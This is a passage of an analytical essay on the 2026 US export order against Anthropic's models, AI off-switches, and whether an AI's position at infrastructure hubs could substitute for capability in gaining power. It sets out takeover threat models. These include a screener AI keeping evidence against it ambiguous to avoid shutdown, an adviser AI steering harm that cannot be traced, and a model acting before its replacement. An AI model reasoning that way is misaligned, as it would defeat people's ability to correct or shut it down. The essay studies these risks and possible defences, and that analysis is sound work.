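| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Still only a set of US organisations | The public worldwide, on Anthropic's own services |

Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back. According to its fuller account, only some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and the company was still discussing access for its other partners, including the foreign ones, with the government.

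Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised officials earlier access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

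Because the government has used this power once, it may not need to use it often. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, and no export order was needed. In August, the administration also finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models but reportedly declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

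### What allied governments learned

Allied governments found that their access to the models depended on Washington as well as on Anthropic. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union negotiated with the White House. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks, but the EU lost that access days later. It is unclear whether the EU's cybersecurity agency had started using the model by then.

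DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that President Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. France would find it hard to do that soon if it wanted the most capable models. The reason is that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to a research note by the German economist Clemens Fuest that DW quotes.

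Brookings argues that the order also hurt the United States, because it gave foreign governments a new reason to want their own AI and so wrecked the administration's plan to export American AI. Any such harm will come slowly, and the officials who signed the order may have left office by then.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon threatened to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that designation. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still going on in July.

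Neither side depended on the other enough to give in. DW puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in June at nearly $47 billion, so the contracts were probably worth less than 2% of it. The label might also put off other customers, though. The Pentagon could buy models from other developers, but part of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

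The June order was far more effective because the government was acting as a regulator. As a customer, the Pentagon could take away only its own business. The Department of Commerce could stop Anthropic from serving any foreigner, which in practice meant cutting off all customers for those two models.

### Being able to stop a system and being willing to

Switching off an AI system takes the technical ability to stop it, the authority to do so and the willingness to accept the consequences. The technical part can be fast. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At ten million payments a day, the six banks' screener would handle about 4,000 more if its provider could stop it in 35 seconds. But a developer's central system can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

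In June, Anthropic obeyed an order even though the legal authority for it was in doubt. The company said it disagreed with the decision, and the letter warned of civil penalties. An order can work before any court has decided whether it is lawful if the company is unwilling to defy it.

Dependence on an AI system makes people less willing to shut it down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that society may gradually hand decisions to automated systems until they become indispensable, and so lose effective control without any sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar argument about the off switch. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They add that stopping one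 component may leave the wider process running, since people and other software may already have acted on its output.

Suppose the six banks suspect that their screener is misdirecting payments. If they are right, leaving it on will cost them 1,000, and switching it off now will prevent that loss. Being without a screener costs 5 a day, and bringing in a replacement takes four days, so switching it off costs 20. They should switch it off if they think there is more than a 2% chance that they are right.

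Some years later, the banks have let their investigators go and cancelled their standby. Stopping the screener now costs 20 a day for 30 days, or 600, so they should act only if they are more than 60% sure it is misbehaving. The switch still works, and the same managers still have the authority to use it. But to stay in use, the screener would now only have to keep the evidence against it ambiguous, whereas before it had to look innocent.

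Neither work measures how far this has gone, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't think it is inevitable. Independent backups, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed changeovers make stopping easier.

The June order was an easy test of willingness. The models had been on the market for only three days, so few customers could have built much around them, and substitutes were available. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden.

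Who bears the losses can matter as much as how large they are. A government that doesn't use a system may switch it off even if thousands of companies depend on it. A bank may make the opposite mistake and keep a harmful screener running because the people whose payments it delays are mostly other banks' customers.

### Which way the balance lies

For now, the AI system is almost always the more dependent side. It needs electricity, hosting, access keys and legal permission, all of which other people control, and losing any one can stop it within hours or days. Its users need only one adequate substitute, which they can find within days or weeks for most uses.

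The provider's position is more mixed. Anthropic can easily do without any one small customer, but when the government ordered it to stop selling two of its products, it could not keep them on sale for even one evening. The United States is in the strongest position of any state, and most of its allies depend on both its government and its companies.

The balance of dependence could shift in an AI system's favor if its users had no adequate substitute. In June, users could switch to other models because the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on those. An order covering every leading model at once would be much more disruptive, and officials might hesitate to give it.

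The balance of dependence could also shift if the system did not depend on any one supplier. A model with copies in several countries, each with its own electricity supply, would survive the loss of any one site. Downloadable models already allow this, but somebody has to pay for the computers and want to keep the copies running.

Dependence on an embedded AI would be hardest to reverse if the people who could shut it off needed the AI in order to do so. For example, a grid operator might rely on a model to balance electricity supply and demand, and the model might run in a data centre on the same grid. Cutting power to that data centre might cause a blackout, unless the operator had kept a simpler control system and staff who could run it.

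Even then, the provider would probably gain more than any particular model, because the provider can swap one version for another. For example, when Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic already passes it to the older Opus 4.8.

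## Can position make up for a lack of superior capability?

Writers on AI takeover usually start from a lead in capability. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's argument that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its AI and everyone else's is wide enough. In past technological races, the leader was often a few months to a few years ahead. A lead that short could still be decisive if AI improved very fast, because the leader's AI might reach superhuman ability while the runner-up's was only beginning to improve quickly.

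The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a dissent added to Grace's post that small groups rarely take over the world with a new technology because they usually gain more by selling it than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

The payment screener is already connected to six banks, so it might need much less of a lead, or none. The argument that such a system could gain great power from its position has five premises:

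1. AI systems occupy hubs that their users cannot quickly replace.
2. The AI system itself, and not only its provider or a state, controls what happens there.
3. It can turn observing or blocking traffic into control over what people do.
4. It can do so before anyone replaces it or shuts it off.
5. The resulting power is broad and lasting.

If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises in this way. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. His numbers don't apply here, because he assumed AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

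Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when something can happen in many ways, which is the theme of Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. With 20 independent hubs and a 3% chance of trouble at each, the chance of trouble at one or more is about 46%. But the hubs may not be independent. For example, if models turn out not to have aims of their own, the argument fails at all 20.

### From sitting at a hub to controlling it

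Competition gives firms a reason to become dependent on AI even if they would prefer not to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a firm whose staff closely oversee every decision will lose out to rivals that let AI decide. They also expect people to stop training for a job once they think AI will take it. A bank could then run short of fraud investigators even if it had not dismissed any.

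The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they distinguish four stages: developers improve models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays. Air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious.

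In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that organisations would need a decade or more to integrate AI. Some have been quicker. Airbnb's models, for example, already handle tens of thousands of interactions with guests and hosts a day. Slow adoption also gives no protection once a system is in place, since an air traffic authority that takes 20 years to install an AI system will probably be slow to remove it.

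The second premise is harder to defend, because providers can change their models and governments can give providers orders. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala describes how an AI that officially only advises a company might still control it, because its advice has never been wrong and no manager will risk their job by going against it. Sotala also lists reasons why owners might deliberately let an AI act freely, including profit, crime, moral conviction and trust in its safety.

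An adviser like this is hard to tell apart from one that is just very good. The directors lose nothing by following its advice as long as it recommends what they would have wanted if they had known as much. Its control is tested only when it recommends something that serves its own ends at the company's expense. If the result is visibly bad, the adviser loses the perfect record that kept everyone obedient. So it would have to limit itself to recommendations whose harm the company couldn't see or couldn't trace back to it.

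Grace points out that AI could do more of the world's work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, if different people control different copies. The second premise therefore holds only if one system matters a great deal by itself or copies act together.

Even a system that controls its hub may only be able to stop things, and the third premise requires more. Carlsmith lists money, computing power, hacking, hired or deceived workers, and political influence as other means an AI seeking power could use. He treats starting position as one input among several. For instance, how much money a system could get depends on where it starts, what it can do, and who is competing with it or constraining it.

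He also observes that an AI could take over automated factories, power grids and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. This may be the best support for the third premise. Where machines carry out the orders, the AI doesn't have to persuade or threaten anybody, so the ability to block actions comes closer to the ability to direct them. This applies to a system that runs a warehouse full of robots, but not to a screener that only holds and releases payments. The warehouse system would still have to be capable enough to find a use for the robots that serves its aims.

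At hubs run by people, an AI's power depends largely on how well it can persuade them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an assistant that reads a manager's messages could exploit what it learns roughly as well as a skilled con artist could. That is still worrying if the assistant reads the messages of thousands of managers, since a con artist has time to target only a few people.

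### Waiting for the right moment

Carlsmith argues that an AI with long-term aims might behave well for years after its deployment because an open attempt to gain power isn't yet worth the risk. A position at a hub makes waiting more attractive, since switching the system off can become more disruptive every year even if the system only does its job.

But this kind of patience takes capability. The system would have to judge which actions people will notice and how they will respond, and keep to a plan over a long period. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make these judgments badly more often and get caught, and he calls such early failures "warning shots". A system that is no more capable than its rivals is a likely source of them, and weaker systems are also easier to correct.

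An embedded model may also not have time to wait. Sotala discusses two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. Each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, because the other might act first. An embedded model faces a similar problem with its own successor. Suppose an attempt today has a 5% chance of success, and waiting a year would raise this to 20%, but there is a 90% chance that the provider replaces the model in the meantime. Waiting then gives the model only a 2% chance, unless its successor shares its aims. A model that reasons this way will act now, even though it will probably fail.

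Failures like that would probably make people more careful. Carlsmith mentions product recalls, new laws and even international bans on some automated systems, and notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He doesn't think warnings are always enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have still not solved climate change. Companies may also respond to a warning by training away the behaviour they saw, which could teach the model only which behaviour gets noticed.

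### What counts as lasting control

Bostrom was rather vague about what a decisive advantage would let its holder do. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a 2026 series by Govind Pimpale, offers a more testable standard. An actor has the advantage if it could keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that its owner would never use therefore doesn't count. Pimpale lists eight kinds of route to this advantage, including drone swarms, cyberweapons, social engineering and "industrial capture". He thinks success is less likely if AI takes months or years to become strongly superhuman, because several projects would then advance together.

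In the second post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale concludes that AI could help a country destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could retaliate, because it could make satellites, missile defence and weapons guidance far cheaper to develop and build. The attacker might need about 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44 interceptors on the ground, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target.

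Only the United States and China could plausibly try this, because they have nuclear arsenals, large defence budgets and leading AI industries. Pimpale estimates that it would take either of them two to five years after gaining a big enough lead in AI. So a large lead in capability does little here without a state's factories, rockets and weapons. An AI system taking this route would need to spend years either running much of a superpower's defence industry or persuading the people who run it. The banks could replace most shared services in less time than that.

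Others doubt that any government would take the gamble. Rodriguez, in a summary of an interview, stresses that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so an attacker could almost never be close to certain that it would work. Destroying 95% of a 400-weapon arsenal would leave 20 weapons.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, in an abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, ask whether the first country to expand into space could shut others out, for example by occupying scarce places such as the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. They estimate about an 85% chance that the first mover gets a big lead that others could recover from, and about a 5% chance that it gets a decisive advantage. These estimates are judgements about an unfamiliar situation, but they fit what happened with payment systems and satellite navigation, where others eventually built their own.

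An AI system could do terrible damage without dominating the world, so Sotala proposes a lower threshold, which he calls a "major strategic advantage". This is a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious harm worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that brought down much of civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. The fifth premise is then unnecessary, because the AI's power need not last beyond the attack.

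In Sotala's example, power comes almost entirely from position. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons, and an AI system with that authority would need no special capability either. Most hubs offer far too little power to cause harm on that scale. A payment screener could bankrupt companies, but it is hard to see how it could kill ten million people.

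### Losing influence without a winner

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI seizing it. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does most of the work, that money will by default stop going to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A state that taxes AI companies' profits instead of citizens' wages will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

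These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the money lobbying against rules that protect human jobs, and then replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Making each AI system do what its designer wants would not be enough, because designers are under competitive pressure themselves.

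This argument still depends on something like the first and fifth premises, that AI becomes hard to do without and that the result lasts. But it doesn't require any system to have aims, make demands or avoid being caught, so it is easier to defend. It also answers a different question, because humans could lose control of the economy without any particular AI system gaining it. In Guzzini's terms, that would be a change in governance rather than a case of power.

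In a milder version, people grow richer while their share of influence falls. This decline would be hard to detect because the usual signs of economic trouble would be missing.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions their assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for errors to be noticed and corrected. If public understanding is already too poor for that, some of the disempowerment has happened before AI adds to it, and the remedies would have to be different.

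Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, which gives companies, regulators and voters many chances to intervene. They argue that the limits on an AI system's power, such as access rights at a bank, should mostly lie outside the system, so that it can't escape them by becoming more intelligent. They also think people can control AI that doesn't share their goals, and that this isn't particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of control deeply wrong, though it agrees with some of their policies.

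External limits matter more for an AI system that depends on its position than for a highly capable one, because the position-dependent system has no special skill for getting around them. But these limits work only while people enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could push people to loosen them one at a time.

### Substitutes or complements?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose capability and position are each scored from 0 to 10. If power were the sum of the two scores, a system with 1 for capability and 9 for position would be as powerful as one with 5 for each. If power were their product, the first system would have a power of 9 and the second 25, and a system with a zero on either score would have no power.

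Whether position can make up for a lack of superior capability seems to depend on what the power is for. In the table, low capability means being no better than models that others can easily get, and a strong position means being a hub that users would need months to replace. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured how well position substitutes for capability.

| Capability | Position | Disruption | Bargaining | Lasting control |
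|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | Slight | None | None |
| Low | Strong | Severe, until users repair or replace it | Good for the provider or a state, poor for the AI | Very unlikely for the AI |
| High | Weak | Severe, if it can break into hubs | Possible, if it can repeat the attack | Unlikely until it gains a position |
| High | Strong | Severe and harder to repair | Good, perhaps even for the AI | Most plausible, but far from certain |

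Position and capability are nearly substitutes for causing disruption. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost billions of dollars without any skill at attacking, and a very capable hacker could do comparable damage without CrowdStrike's position. A system with low capability but a strong position can even cause a catastrophe if its hub controls something deadly enough.

In bargaining, position can partly make up for a lack of superior capability. A provider with an ordinary product can charge more once its customers would find it expensive to leave, so its bargaining power comes mostly from its position. The AI itself would still struggle to state a demand and be believed, though greater skill would help with both.

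An AI system needs both position and capability to keep control, because those it controls will keep trying to escape. It has to notice each new attempt and work out how to stop it. If it can't keep up, it will eventually lose its position, however strong that position was at first.

When someone holds a powerful position without being able to use it, other people tend to use it for them. Many hereditary rulers kept power for life without any unusual ability, but they didn't always exercise it themselves. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and for years his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed in his name. If an AI system couldn't use its position, the people who used it instead would probably be at the provider or in a government.

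The exception would be an AI that people obey out of habit, like Sotala's corporate adviser. It could keep its influence for a long time without outwitting anyone, as long as nobody tried to take that influence away. But if it never does anything people would resist, it is hard to say that it controls them.

### Does capability bring position with it?

If a sufficiently capable system could gain any position it wanted, position would hardly matter as a separate source of power. Bostrom leans toward this view. *superintelligence 8*, a post from the same reading group as Grace's, reports that he attributes humans' dominance over other animals to slightly wider mental abilities, a claim that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans needed tools, culture and large-scale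 cooperation as well as intelligence to gain that kind of control.

Readers of Grace's post argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One took it as proof that a few hundred people with better technology can defeat millions, noting that it happened twice. Others replied that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, that diseases they brought killed many of their enemies, and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

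Hostage-taking is the most relevant part of the story, especially in the Inca empire, which was so centralised that a small force could control a hub by capturing the ruler. The Spaniards needed some superiority to capture him, but much less than they would have needed to fight everyone. The Aztec empire was a looser alliance that left local rulers in place, so its ruler was less of a hub, and the Spaniards depended heavily on the peoples who joined them against the empire.

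A capable AI can also earn a position by being useful. Customers choose the best model, which brings its provider traffic, data and dependent users. Christiano expects this commercial path, which gives the position to the provider first. In the discussion, he added that an economically dominant company is more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's.

High capability makes positions easier to get, but getting them is still rarely quick or safe. A system that breaks into a hub keeps it only until someone notices, and a system that earns its place has to satisfy its users along the way. The more capable the system is compared with the people guarding the hub, the less these obstacles matter. For an AI far beyond human ability, they might not matter at all, and Bostrom's account would be the better guide.

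Position matters more when systems have similar capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adversaries can match the best AI within months, whereas a hub such as Swift took decades to build. If good models become cheap and common, a slightly better model won't give anyone much power for long, but being the system that all six banks already use still might.

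It also follows that people can limit this kind of power without slowing AI down. Kapoor and Narayanan object to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands as a main defence, because it relies on a single chokepoint, and would rather spread defences across society. Davidson and his co-authors, who worry about coups, want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Either policy would weaken the first premise, even if nobody could tell whether a given model had aims of its own.
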